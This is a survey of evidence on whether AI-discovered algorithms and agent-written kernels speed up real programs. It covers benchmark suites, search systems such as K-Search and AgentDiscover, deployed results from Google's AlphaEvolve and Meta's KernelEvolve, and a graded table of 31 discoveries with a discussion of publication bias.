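Google has a similar suite of 50 kernels for its TPUs, called JaxBench. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MaxKernel*, used it to test a system of agents that plan, write, debug and profile kernels. Voss (2026), in *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x*, reports that MaxKernel's average speedup was 1.58× on the suite and 2.32× over human-written code on eight "production kernels". The *MaxKernel* abstract describes the larger workloads only as coming from open-source models. Averages like these can also hide many tasks without a gain.

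*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) collects 722 scientific-computing kernels, including loops, pieces of scientific programs and machine-learning models. A separate judge checks each submission on hidden random inputs and times it. The agents' code ran up to 5.0 times as fast as code from automatic parallelizers, which rewrite ordinary loops to use many processor cores.

Budanaz and colleagues also ran the programs on a second machine. Of those without device-specific code, 93–99% still gave correct answers. The kernels that sped up most on the first machine mostly did so on the second too, with a rank correlation of at least 0.84, where 1 means an identical order. This is compatible with the large differences that *KernelBenchX* found, because the size of a speedup can change a lot between machines while the order stays the same.

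*Accelerate Bench* (2026) consists of 32 complete programs for ordinary processors, so it measures speedups of the whole job rather than of a kernel that may take up little of the running time. Each agent has up to eight hours, after which a verifier rebuilds the final program from its source and times it. The two best agents made the program at least twice as fast on 22 or more tasks (about 69%), one of the most favorable results on any suite. However, the speedups are measured against the programs as the agents received them, and a program that nobody has tuned much is easier to speed up than heavily tuned code such as FlashAttention.

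### Comparisons between search systems

Many 2026 papers compare search systems on a shared set of tasks. These comparisons help people who build such systems, but they are a poor guide to how often machines beat human code.

Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *K-Search*, at UC Berkeley, tested their system on kernels from FlashInfer, a library for running language models. K-Search keeps a tree of ideas, each with a priority that a language model assigns:

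1. The system takes the idea with the highest priority.
2. It writes and times one program after another for that idea, until a set number in a row bring no improvement.
3. The language model adds new ideas to the tree, changes priorities and deletes ideas that look hopeless.

A good idea can still succeed after a buggy first implementation. In one run, the model dropped a design that split the stored keys among several processors, then added the splitting to a better design, where it worked.

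With the same number of trials, K-Search's kernels were on average 2.10 times as fast as OpenEvolve's, and 14.3 times as fast on a mixture-of-experts kernel. But a kernel can be faster than OpenEvolve's and still slower than FlashInfer's own. An early design in the run above reached only 34% of the speed of its human-written reference. On a separate contest task, a protein-folding step called TriMul, K-Search beat the human record with a time of 1,030 microseconds on an H100.

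OpenEvolve may also be a weak baseline. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared search strategies at equal budgets and found that none was reliably the best. Variants of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler methods. They also warn that most comparisons use too few runs to distinguish a better method from luck, because results vary so much between runs.

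Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, took a broader set of 24 problems. Their system lets a coding agent plan its own search. A database records every attempt, and a fresh agent takes over when the old one stalls. Its problems are:

- seven past contests on AtCoder, a Japanese programming site;
- six tasks in mathematical optimization, and two mathematical inequalities;
- five systems tasks, two GPU kernels and Anthropic's "kernel builder" task, which measures a program in processor cycles;
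- one task in biology, removing noise from measurements of single cells.

AgentDiscover's programs would have placed first against the human competitors in all seven contests. On the 11 optimization and systems tasks, it matched or beat every earlier system that used the same language model. It improved the best published bound for one of the inequalities. On the kernel builder task, it reached 960 cycles, the lowest count among the systems compared, all of which used Claude Opus 5 with the same budget.

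Solutions to at most eight of the 24 problems, the systems and kernel tasks, could make a program faster. The contests reward better answers within a time limit, and the inequalities reward better constructions.

### DuoDiscover and the prefetching contest

Testing a candidate program often takes far longer than writing it. In DuoDiscover, which Shubham Agarwal, Akshat Gupta and colleagues published in October 2026, agents write quick approximate tests as well as programs, and only candidates that do well on these tests go on to the full test. Kon, Jain and colleagues adapted this method at Google to a problem where one full test takes more than a day, in *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy* (2026).

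A prefetcher is a circuit that guesses which data a program will need and moves it into the cache early. Researchers compare designs in the Data Prefetching Championship, where a simulator runs recorded programs on a model of a processor. The contest has 610 recordings for one core and 483 combinations of four programs that share a cache. Kon and colleagues let their agents search with only 131 of the recordings and about 15 of the combinations, and kept the rest for the final evaluation. In 13 days, the agents screened roughly 19,800 designs with quick tests and 1,521 on the search set, and 22 went to the full contest.

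With the best design, the simulated processor completed 9.2% more instructions per clock cycle than with the contest's baseline. The human champion gained 3.5%, and ArchAgent v2, an earlier AI system, gained 3.9%. Even with the largest cache halved, the new prefetcher came out 0.9% ahead of the baseline with the full cache.

This is a convincing win over expert work, because the agents did not control the rules or most of the test data. But the result comes from a simulator, and the prefetcher needs a new chip, so it does not make programs faster on existing machines.

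Kon and colleagues checked two ways of shortening the full test on eight published designs. Running a shorter stretch of every recording ranked the designs in nearly the same order as the full test, but running fewer recordings changed which design came first. A search that relied on fewer recordings could have spent days improving the wrong designs.

### Default libraries and expert code

Success rates against a default library are much easier to find than those against an expert's best code. The last two rows below come from the attention kernels in the previous section, where each case is an input shape of a single kernel.

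| Test | Baseline | Share of cases where the machine's code was faster |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, first tests, 2025 | Eager PyTorch | under 20% on average |
| KernelBench-Verified, GPT-5.5 | PyTorch with TF32 | 53% |
| SOL-ExecBench, Cursor | PyTorch code optimized by agents | 63% |
| SOL-ExecBench, WarpSpeed | PyTorch code optimized by agents | 90% |
| KernelSeek on the B200 | Fastest human-written attention kernel for each shape | 51% of 124 shapes (ties included) |
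| Nvidia's AVO on the B200 | FlashAttention-4 | 93% of 80 shapes |

The shares against experts look respectable, but the margins are small. AVO's and KernelSeek's kernels were only 3% and 7% faster than their baselines, while WarpSpeed was on average 2.24 times as fast as its own. AI developers have concentrated their efforts on attention, so these two attention rows don't represent kernels in general. In *KernelShift* (2026), a benchmark that follows kernels across generations of hardware, machine-written kernels were 6.0 times as fast as a weak reference but only 0.57 to 0.69 times as fast as a strong one.

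Experts also did better in large, existing programs, at least until recently. SWE-fficiency, a suite from November 2025, has 498 tasks from nine Python libraries, including NumPy and pandas. An agent receives a library's source code and a slow program that uses it, and must speed the program up without failing the library's tests. The score is the agent's speedup divided by a human expert's. Agents at the time averaged below 0.15. If an expert made a program ten times as fast, a score of 0.15 means the agent made it 1.5 times as fast. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap has probably narrowed.

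*ISO-Bench* (2026) applies the same idea to programs that run language models. Its 54 tasks are improvements that developers had already made, 39 to vLLM and 15 to SGLang. The benchmark measures speed and also uses a language model to check whether the agent's patch addresses the actual bottleneck and how its approach compares with the human one. Speed measurements alone overstated the agents' abilities by up to 20%.

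Systems researchers at Berkeley went straight to published expert work. *Barbarians at the Gate* sounds like an attack on the profession, but *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) is mostly a set of case studies, three of which start from algorithms that people had presented at leading conferences:

- scheduling a long job on cloud machines that are cheap because the provider can take them back at any moment, so that the job still meets its deadline;
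- spreading the parts of a mixture-of-experts model over several GPUs so that none of them has too much to do;
- speeding up database queries that call a language model on every row;
- ordering database transactions so that they get in each other's way less often.

The first of these lowers the cost of computing but not the running time. Because the researchers chose the problems themselves, the studies can show that a search competes with published work on a given problem, but they give no success rate.

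### Production, tuning and contamination

A suite counts a program as a success when it passes the tests and runs faster, but people who maintain real software want more than that. Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026), in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, ran a model for 11 hours on Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building AI agents with nearly 17,000 tests. Human reviewers accepted two of its optimizations and rejected four. The accepted two cut the time to prepare a long session by about 40% and the time to load the package by 21%. A suite that checked only tests and timings might have counted some of the rejected four as successes. The whole-model test in the previous section showed a similar gap between passing separate tests and working in practice.

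Suites also don't distinguish between new algorithms and good use of old ones. K-Search combined standard techniques well, such as splitting the keys and merging the attention heads. The usual way to beat eager PyTorch is to merge operations, which compilers have long done. Most parts of Google's prefetcher also belong to known families, which the contest's human entrants use too. But the rules forbade changing how the cache chooses what to throw out, and the search found a way around this. The prefetcher requests data that is already in the cache, which makes the cache treat it as recently used and keep it. Kon and colleagues compare the effect to older methods of reserving cache space, so the purpose isn't new, but the method looks more like a discovery than a changed setting.

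The third problem is contamination. A language model may have seen solutions during training, in which case its success reflects memory as well as skill. The tasks in ISO-Bench come from changes that are now part of vLLM and SGLang, so the answers are public. AtCoder publishes contestants' programs after each contest, which weakens the comparison with the humans who competed without seeing them. Kon and colleagues rejected any design identical to one of the eight published contest entries, but a model can easily rewrite a known design in different code. Nvidia keeps the baseline programs for SOL-ExecBench secret, which at least prevents agents from copying those.

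A 90% success rate on a benchmark suite can be accurate even if few or none of the algorithms included are new. This matters for counting discoveries, but not much to someone who only wants a faster program, because a known method still saves time if nobody had applied it to that program before.

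## Gains reported from deployed systems

Since 2025 Google and Meta have reported savings from machine-written rules and kernels that run in their data centers. The reports include measured effects on whole jobs under real load, which timing tests and benchmark suites can't provide. But outsiders can check very little of this evidence. AlphaDev's sorting routines in libc++ are an exception, because anyone can read and time them.

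Some algorithms discovered by machines shorten running time, while others free up machines, save storage or give better answers in the same time.

### Google's scheduling rule

Google's data centers run on Borg, a program that assigns each incoming job to a machine. Each job needs processor capacity (CPU) and memory. If a machine runs out of one, whatever is left of the other is "stranded" because no new job can use it. Assigning jobs well is a version of online bin packing, the problem FunSearch was applied to, with two sizes per item instead of one.

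An early version of AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that Borg used to score machines. Novikov and colleagues give the new rule in full. Let c be the share of a machine's free CPU that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + c/m + m/c).

Borg prefers machines with high scores, though it also weighs other objectives. Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 8 gigabytes of memory, and three machines have room for it:

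- With 4 CPUs and 16 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5, and the score is −3.0.
- With 4 CPUs and 80 gigabytes free, c is 0.5 and m is 0.1, and the score is −5.8.
- With 20 CPUs and 80 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.1, and the score is −2.2.

The machine with 4 CPUs and 80 gigabytes of memory ranks last because the job would take half its CPUs and leave most of its memory idle. The emptiest machine ranks first, whereas the standard best-fit rule would choose a fuller one.

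The search scored candidates in a simulator that used past workloads from Google's data centers. Google then tested the best rule on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, and rolled it out to the entire fleet. Measurements after the rollout matched the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, equivalent to 7,000 machines in a fleet of a million. It fits more jobs on the same machines but doesn't make any job run faster.

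The formula is a discovery rather than a tuned parameter because it has no adjustable constants and nobody had listed it as an option. Its grade is "deployed".

### One percent of Gemini's training time

AlphaEvolve's gain in training Gemini also comes from a decision rule. Google's TPUs multiply large matrices in tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and the operations around the product. Engineers can use an autotuner, which they must rerun whenever a shape changes, or write a rule that picks a tile size for any shape. AlphaEvolve rewrote such a rule and timed each version on real TPUs. Google collected realistic shapes from users of the multiplication code, used half of them in the search and kept the other half for the final test.

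The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule, and Gemini's training took 1% less time. By Amdahl's law, that puts the kernel at 4 to 5% of the training time, depending on what "23% faster" means. Suppose training used to take 100 days, so that the saving is one day:

- If the kernel does 1.23 times as much work per second, its running time falls by 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%. It must have taken 1/0.187, or about 5.3 days.
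- If the kernel takes 23% less time, it must have taken 1/0.23, or about 4.3 days.

Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only four to five days. A second speedup of the same size would save about 0.8 days, because the kernel would already take less time after the first. To save ten days, the search would have to find 23% speedups in kernels that together take up about half of the training time.

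The estimate of 4 to 5% is rough because a reported saving of 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put the kernel's share between 2% and 8%. The 23% is also an average over many shapes, and the shapes that matter most for Gemini may have gained more or less.

The tile-size rule counts as a discovery, though less clearly than the Borg result. A tile size is a setting, but AlphaEvolve wrote the rule that chooses it, and the rule also worked on shapes outside the search. Google hasn't published the rule, so outsiders can't tell how much it differs from the old one. Google compared it only with the experts' rule. An autotuner that works on one shape at a time might have found tile sizes as good or better, though engineers would have had to rerun it for each new shape.

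The result still gets the grade "deployed" because the rule runs in production and Google reports its effect on the whole job. Google also says the search saved time, taking days where engineers had needed months.

### A TPU circuit and a database

AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices. The goal was to save chip area and power, not to shorten running time directly. Chip designers confirmed that the change was correct, and Google put it into an upcoming TPU. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the software that turns designs into chip layouts found the same improvement independently, so the finished chip would probably have had it without AlphaEvolve.

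A year later, in May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that Google regularly uses AlphaEvolve in TPU design. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, described a circuit design as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next chips. Neither report includes a figure for area, power or speed, so the TPU work does not qualify for the grade "deployed".

The 2026 report gives a figure for Spanner, Google's large distributed database. Spanner keeps data in log-structured merge trees, which collect new records in memory and then write them to storage as sorted files. A background process called compaction later merges these files into larger ones, so the database writes the same data several times. Write amplification is the amount of data written to storage divided by the amount in the original request.

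AlphaEvolve changed Spanner's compaction rules and cut write amplification by 20%. If Spanner had written ten bytes for every byte a customer saved, it would now write eight. This reduces traffic to storage devices and wear on them, and it may leave more capacity for customers' queries. But a database can also write less by merging files less often, and then each query has to search more files. Google doesn't report how read speed changed, or whether AlphaEvolve wrote new logic or mostly adjusted thresholds, so the evidence is thinner than for the Borg rule.

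For cache replacement, the 2026 report gives only the development time saved. AlphaEvolve found better policies in two days, a task that had taken people months.

### Magellan and the size of programs

According to the same report, AlphaEvolve provided insights for compilers that cut software's storage footprint by nearly 9%. This figure probably comes from Magellan, a project that used AlphaEvolve to rewrite decision rules in the LLVM compiler. Google doesn't name the project, but Magellan's average saving is 8.79%, and several of its developers are among the report's contributors.

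A compiler translates a program into machine instructions. It also decides whether to *inline* a function, which means copying the function's code into the place that calls it. If 50 places call a 100-byte function, inlining it everywhere adds thousands of bytes. If only one place calls it, the compiler can delete the original after copying it, and the program shrinks. The compiler can also remove copied code that it finds does nothing in that place.

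In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) started from a rule that never inlines functions and scored each new rule by the size of an internal Google search application. After a day and a half, the best rule made the application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's standard rule did. That rule has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's, which also serves other purposes. Its main idea is to aggressively inline functions with only one caller.

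This project separates finding a rule from tuning it more clearly than most. The language model wrote the logic and left the numbers for an ordinary autotuner to fill in. With this split, the search passed 5% in about five hours, and the share of candidates that failed to compile or run properly fell from over 65% to 13%. A comparison with LLVM's own rule after the same amount of tuning would have been useful.

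Magellan's rule made more than ten production programs 8.79% smaller on average than LLVM's standard rule did. Google's existing neural network for the same decision made them 8.52% smaller, so switching from the network to the new rule would shrink programs by only about 0.3%. The new rule's practical advantage is that engineers can read and maintain it like any other code.

Magellan found much smaller gains in running time. The test program was clang, LLVM's own C++ compiler, and the baseline already used the strongest standard optimizations, including a profile of how the program behaves when it runs. Several attempts failed before one worked:

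1. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search got stuck 2.4% behind the baseline after 60 rounds.
2. With Gemini 3 Pro, it was still no better than the baseline after 100 rounds, which took about a week.
3. Gemini 3 Pro then continued from the best rule that Gemini 2.5 Pro had found, and ended up 0.61% ahead.

The 0.61% speedup may not carry over to other programs, because the search scored its rules on the same clang benchmark. For register allocation, which means deciding which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage, the best new rule was still 0.15% slower than the human-written one. Chen and colleagues present the rules as code that Google could ship, but they don't report that any product uses them, so on this evidence the speedup counts only as "timed".

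### Meta's KernelEvolve

Meta has reported much larger gains than Google. *KernelEvolve* (2026), a post on Meta's engineering blog, describes a system that writes kernels for the models that choose advertisements. Meta runs these models on Nvidia and AMD chips and on its own chip, MTIA. The system keeps a tree of candidate kernels, times them, and gives the measurements to a language model, which writes the next versions. For MTIA, it also looks up Meta's internal manuals, because no public model has been trained on code for that chip.

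KernelEvolve's two headline results are for whole ads models: it raised the inference throughput of Andromeda by over 60% on Nvidia GPUs, and the training throughput of another model by over 25% on MTIA. A 60% gain in throughput means 37.5% less machine time per request. If the whole gain came from faster kernels, the old kernels must have taken up at least 37.5% of the original running time, or 75% if the new ones are twice as fast. The Gemini kernel took up only 4 to 5% of the time.

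Such a large share is plausible because ads models use many unusual operations that chip makers' libraries don't cover. Meta says the Andromeda baseline already used PyTorch's compiler and those libraries, so it was stronger than the eager PyTorch baseline in many benchmark studies. The result counts as deployed, but outsiders can't examine the gain because the post doesn't name the GPU or the kernels that changed, and it gives no running times.

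A longer paper, *KernelEvolve* (2026), has more detail on individual kernels. Its overview gives speedups of up to 17× over PyTorch, usually for one chip or one favorable shape. The case studies further on include less favorable conditions:

| Kernel | Speedup in the overview | Speedup in other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional convolution | 6.5× (on MTIA v3) | 1.06–1.62× on four Nvidia and AMD GPUs, against a common workaround |
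| Feature interactions in the WuKong model | 4.0× | close to 1× for models with many features |
| Feed-forward step in the InterFormer model | 2.5× | 1.2–1.4× for batches above 512 |
| MapId (replaces IDs with table positions) | 4.1× (on MTIA v2i) | 0.80–1.36× on the newer MTIA v3 |
| MBDT (sorts numbers into ranges) | 9.3× (on MTIA v2i) | 2.3–3.1× on MTIA v3 |
| Batch Event Truncate (shortens user histories) | 9.8× | 1.4× in another production case |

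InterFormer's speedup depends on batch size. It reaches 2.0 to 2.6× only for small batches, and is mostly 1.2 to 1.4× for batches of 1,024, the size Meta's production systems use. Batch Event Truncate had a speedup of 2× in an end-to-end production benchmark, compared with 9.8× for the best production shape.

Most of the gains come from merging operations. For the convolution, PyTorch launches five kernels on an H100, several of which only rearrange data in memory. The new version launches two, which made it 2.30 times as fast as PyTorch's own routine on the shape Meta uses in production. Many PyTorch users avoid that routine by treating the data as a flat image, and the new version was 1.62 times as fast as this workaround. On a much larger shape that Meta doesn't use in production, it ran at about half the workaround's speed.

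The new MBDT kernel is faster than binary search despite doing more operations, an example of the usual gap between operation counts and running time. Binary search, the textbook way to find which range a number belongs to, halves the list of range borders at each step. The new kernel compares the number with every border and counts how many are below it. With three to ten borders, as in Meta's models, this simple loop is faster because it has no branches and handles many numbers at once.

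Engineers have long used counting and merging, so most of these kernels are new programs built from known methods. The search also tuned settings such as tile sizes. The kernel for Batch Event Truncate comes closest to a discovered procedure. It processes all features of a user's history together, whereas Meta's earlier code handled them one at a time because the bookkeeping across the nested lists was awkward.

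Some of the speedups come from adding software that was missing. The older MTIA chip lacked several operations that MapId and MBDT need, so PyTorch sent that work to an ordinary processor and waited for the results. If a chip can't prepare a model's input data, Meta may have to do so on separate servers, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay to a system that must respond in under 100 milliseconds. A correct kernel is therefore valuable to Meta even if it isn't especially fast.

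Meta's system measures in advance where each new kernel is faster and uses the old code everywhere else. For a single feature with a limit of 100 events, for example, the new truncation kernel took 0.313 milliseconds, while PyTorch's took 0.148. The paper lists this as a speedup of 1.0×, presumably because the old code would run instead.

### AlphaEvolve's customers

Google has sold access to AlphaEvolve since a private preview in December 2025. Its report of May 2026 named five commercial customers:

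| Customer | Task | Reported gain | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna (payments) | Training a large model | 2× training speed, better model quality | Shorter running time |
| Schrödinger (chemistry software) | Training and running models of the forces between atoms | About 4× | Shorter running time |
| Substrate (chip manufacturing) | Simulating how light prints circuits on silicon | "Multi-fold", no number | Shorter running time |
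| FM Logistic (warehouses) | Planning routes | 10.4% more efficient | Better answers |
| WPP (advertising) | Predicting how campaigns will do | 10% more accurate | Better answers |

FM Logistic's new routes save over 15,000 kilometers a year, mostly distance that warehouse staff would have walked or driven. If that is 10.4% of the total, the staff had covered about 145,000 kilometers a year, or 400 a day. The company benefits from the shorter routes, but the program that plans them may run no faster than before.

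When Google opened the service to everyone in July, Klarna's engineers reported that the search had tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks and found "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". If those rewrites changed the model itself, the 2× speedup compares training runs for two different models rather than measuring how much faster one program became. Klarna reports that quality improved, so the change was worthwhile either way.

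*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) collects statements from 16 organizations. Six describe faster programs, and four of those include a figure. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, reports an improvement of 15 to 20%. Kinaxis, which makes supply-chain software, reports over 90% less running time, equivalent to a speedup of more than ten times. But its chief technology officer says the result came from "early testing" on benchmark datasets, so it isn't a gain in production.

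Most of the other customers report better answers, such as more accurate forecasts. None of the statements includes the old or new program, so readers can't tell whether AlphaEvolve found an algorithm or adjusted parameters. All the customer speedups are "timed" at best, and the hardware is unknown for Schrödinger and Klarna.

### How far to trust these figures

The companies chose which problems to work on and which results to announce. Alexander Novikov, one of AlphaEvolve's developers, told VentureBeat that the team looks for critical pieces where a speedup would have the most impact. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the successes weak evidence about a typical kernel. Neither Google nor Meta has published a list of the production problems on which its system failed. The Magellan paper is the main exception, since it reports plateaus and a register allocator that never overtook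 the human rule.

Baselines are another weak point, because phrases such as "existing expert-designed heuristic" or "highly optimized" don't show how much time people had spent on the old code. Google's figures also leave out the computing that the searches used, which would matter for a saving as small as 1%. Davis judged the gains at Google impressive but added that he couldn't evaluate them in depth because the company had released too little information.

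Outsiders cannot replicate most of these results because they don't have Google's fleet or Meta's ads models. Google also has a commercial interest in the figures. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* points out that every performance figure in the July announcement came from Google or its customers. Companies can also claim more in an announcement than in the paper behind it. Meta's blog post describes all 250 of its KernelBench kernels as both correct and faster than PyTorch, while its paper presents the same result as evidence of correctness.

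The companies have good reasons to trust their own numbers. A large fleet lets them measure effects that would be lost in the noise on one machine, and Google found the same gain after the Borg rollout as in its simulator. By May 2025 the rule had been in production for over a year, and a company has little reason to keep a scheduling rule that wastes machines. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) repeated the 0.7% and 1% figures that December, which suggests Google still stood by them but isn't a new measurement.

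Google also limited its discovered rules to choices that could waste time or space but couldn't produce a wrong answer. The Borg rule only ranks machines that have room for the job, the tiling rule only chooses how to cut up a matrix product, and Magellan's rule only decides about calls that the compiler may safely inline. Engineers can read and debug the rules' code, which is why Google preferred AlphaEvolve to a neural network for Borg. Kernels written from scratch, like Meta's, can produce wrong results, so they need numerical tests before deployment.

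The smallest figures are the most credible. Google measured the 0.7% across its whole fleet and reports the 1% for all of Gemini's training, so neither depends on a favorable shape or on guesses about how much time a kernel takes. Meta's 60% is also for a whole model, but judging how much of it came from better algorithms would require the old running times and a list of the replaced kernels.

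## How many discoveries made real programs faster

The table below lists 31 machine-discovered algorithms published since 2022. Nineteen of them have a measured gain on a real machine. Outsiders have timed five against a strong existing program, and four run in production with a measured gain. Three of those four save running time, two of them by about 1%.

### The counting rules

- Each row is one discovery. Results of the same kind that a team published together share a row, so AlphaEvolve's 13 mathematical records count once.
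- Each row has the highest grade that the discovery has reached, even if other people's later work earned it.
- The search must have written new steps or rules. This excludes tuned numbers, such as the small improvements to the laser method. The mark ° means that the search wrote a new program but that its methods were mostly known, or that their novelty is unclear.
- The source must describe the change well enough to judge it. This excludes AlphaEvolve's commercial customers and Google's Spanner database. Counting Spanner would raise the number of deployed discoveries to five.
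- Programs known only from benchmark suites or collections of case studies are left out. So are quantum circuits, because no existing machine can run most of them.

The list covers well-documented cases and isn't complete. The last column gives the gain in the whole job where somebody measured it, with gains for single routines in brackets.

| Domain | Discovery | Grade | Baseline | Gain in the whole job |
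|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | AlphaTensor's schemes for small shapes | Confirmed | Chip makers' GEMM, mostly | Prompt reading 11–18% faster |
| Matrices | AlphaTensor's chip-tuned schemes | Timed | Standard GEMM | Not measured (8.5–10.3%) |
| Matrices | AlphaTensor's 47 products, modulo 2 | Paper only | 49 products | None shown |
| Matrices | AlphaEvolve's 48 products | Confirmed | Apple's GEMM | Not measured (about 1.2×) |
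| Matrices | AlphaEvolve's other small schemes | Paper only | Earlier counts | None shown |
| Matrices | Flip-graph schemes for 79 formats | Paper only | Earlier counts | None shown |
| Matrices | OpenAI's exponent 9/4 | Paper only | Exponent 2.371 | None shown |
| Sorting | AlphaDev's sorts of three to five numbers | Deployed | Old libc++ | 1–2% on long arrays |
| Hashing | AlphaDev's hash for short keys | Timed | Not named | Not measured (30%) |
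| Decoding | AlphaDev's VarInt routine | Timed | Human routine | Not measured (about 3×) |
| Combinatorics | FunSearch's cap sets | Paper only | 496 points | Construction, no running time |
| Combinatorics | AlphaEvolve's 13 mathematical records | Paper only | Earlier records | Construction, no running time |
| Combinatorics | AlphaEvolve's Ramsey and travelling-salesman graphs | Paper only | Earlier bounds | Construction, no running time |
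| Combinatorics | FunSearch's packing rules | Paper only | Best fit | 2% fewer bins, time not measured |
| Combinatorics | Evolved cache-eviction rules | Paper only | 14 known rules | Fewer misses, in simulation |
| Combinatorics | AE-Kissat-MAB | Confirmed | Kissat-public | 6 more of 400 formulas solved |
| Combinatorics | SATLUTION | Timed | Kissat-public | 16 more of 400 formulas solved |
| Combinatorics | Specialized SAT solvers ° | Confirmed | Rival contest solvers | Faster in two of five real systems |
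| Combinatorics | OpenAI's satisfiability algorithm | Paper only | Trying every choice | None at usable sizes |
| Systems | AlphaEvolve's Borg rule | Deployed | Google's earlier rule | 0.7% of computing resources |
| Systems | AlphaEvolve's tile-size rule | Deployed | Experts' rule | 1% of Gemini's training time |
| Kernels | AlphaEvolve's attention kernel | Timed | Compiler output | Not measured (32%) |
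| Systems | AlphaEvolve's TPU circuit | Paper only | Earlier circuit | No figure |
| Systems | Magellan's inlining rules | Timed | LLVM's standard rules | 0.61% on one compiler |
| Kernels | OpenEvolve's splitting rule | Timed | FlashAttention-3 | Not measured (1.2× on two shapes) |
| Kernels | AVO's attention kernel | Timed | FlashAttention-4 | Not measured (3%) |
| Kernels | KernelSeek's attention kernels ° | Timed | Fastest rival on each shape | Not measured (7–10%) |
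| Kernels | Sakana AI's revised kernels ° | Timed | Eager PyTorch | Not measured (up to 2.5×) |
| Kernels | CAKE's kernel for Kimi Delta Attention ° | Timed | Official kernel | Not measured (2.05×) |
| Kernels | Meta's KernelEvolve ° | Deployed | Compiled PyTorch and chip makers' libraries | Over 60% more requests for one ads model |
| Systems | Google's prefetcher | Paper only | Contest baseline | 9.2% more instructions per cycle, in simulation |

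For ten of the 19 discoveries with a measured gain, nobody has published a measurement for a whole job.

### Shares by domain

"At least confirmed" means confirmed or deployed, although outsiders have timed only one of the four deployed discoveries, AlphaDev's sorts.

| Domain | Rows | At least timed | At least confirmed | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 7 | 3 (43%) | 2 (29%) | 0 |
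| Sorting, hashing and decoding | 3 | 3 (100%) | 1 (33%) | 1 (33%) |
| Combinatorics | 9 | 3 (33%) | 2 (22%) | 0 |
| Kernels and systems code | 12 | 10 (83%) | 3 (25%) | 3 (25%) |
| All | 31 | 19 (61%) | 8 (26%) | 4 (13%) |

There are so few rows that changing one row's grade moves the overall share by three percentage points and the share for matrix multiplication by 14. The domains differ most in the share graded at least "timed". The share graded at least "confirmed" ranges only from 22% to 33%.

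The overall shares change with the counting rules, though not by much:

| Rule | Rows | At least timed | At least confirmed | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rows | 31 | 61% | 26% | 13% |
| Without constructions that have no running time | 28 | 68% | 29% | 14% |
| Each system once, at its best grade | 17 | 71% | 35% | 18% |
| Without the rows marked ° | 26 | 54% | 23% | 12% |

Leaving out the three constructions changes only the results for combinatorics. The share of discoveries that were at least timed rises from 33% to 50%, and the share that were at least confirmed rises from 22% to 33%. These higher shares are the fairer measure of how often discoveries improve speed.

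Counting each system once matters because a few systems produced most of the list. AlphaEvolve has nine rows, and Google's systems together have 18. But this method favors systems that people tried on many problems. AlphaEvolve, for example, counts as one deployed system although four of its nine rows are paper only. The method also raises the share of successful systems within single domains, to two confirmed out of four for matrix multiplication and seven timed out of eight for kernels and systems code.

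Under every rule, roughly a quarter to a third of the discoveries have either been timed by an outsider or had a measured gain in production. Between 12% and 18% are deployed.

### Publication bias

These shares describe published discoveries, and teams publish their successes far more often than their failures. Suppose a fraction s of all attempts succeed, and teams publish every success but only a fraction u of the failures. The success rate among published attempts is then

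s / (s + u(1 − s)).

If one attempt in five succeeds, and teams publish every success but only one failure in twenty, the success rate among published attempts is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.04), or 83%. This is also the share of kernels and systems code that is at least timed. The true success rate could be 20% or much higher, and we can't tell which from the published record.

The bias also differs between domains. A lower multiplication count can be published even if no program runs faster, so matrix multiplication has many paper-only rows. New kernels that are slower than the old ones are rarely published, so the high share for kernels is weak evidence of how often a search for a faster kernel succeeds. On the fixed tasks of the stricter KernelBench, GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch only 53% of the time.

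AlphaEvolve's mathematical results are a rare case in which the number of attempts is roughly known. It made 13 improvements at a success rate of about 20%, which implies about 65 attempts, about 50 of them without an improvement. DeepMind wrote in its online material that it had left out, "to avoid clutter", the problems where AlphaEvolve only matched the record, a justification that Davis called lame.

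The gains chosen for announcements are also not always gains in speed. Novikov and colleagues' May 2026 report gives ten numerical gains, and only two are shorter running times. Most of the others are better answers. For example, a neural network for planning power grids found workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%, and a program that corrects DNA sequencing data led to 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants.

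Secrecy, however, biases the count downward. A company that finds a faster kernel for its own servers doesn't need to publish it, and publication may help competitors. Google had used its Borg rule for more than a year before it announced AlphaEvolve. The deployed share could therefore understate what companies run, even if it overstates the success rate.

### The delay from discovery to use

A discovery's grade can change over time. The 48-product scheme was "paper only" when Google announced it in May 2025, and within weeks Davis doubted that it had any practical value. By November 2026 it had reached "confirmed", though without a clear gain over Strassen's method.

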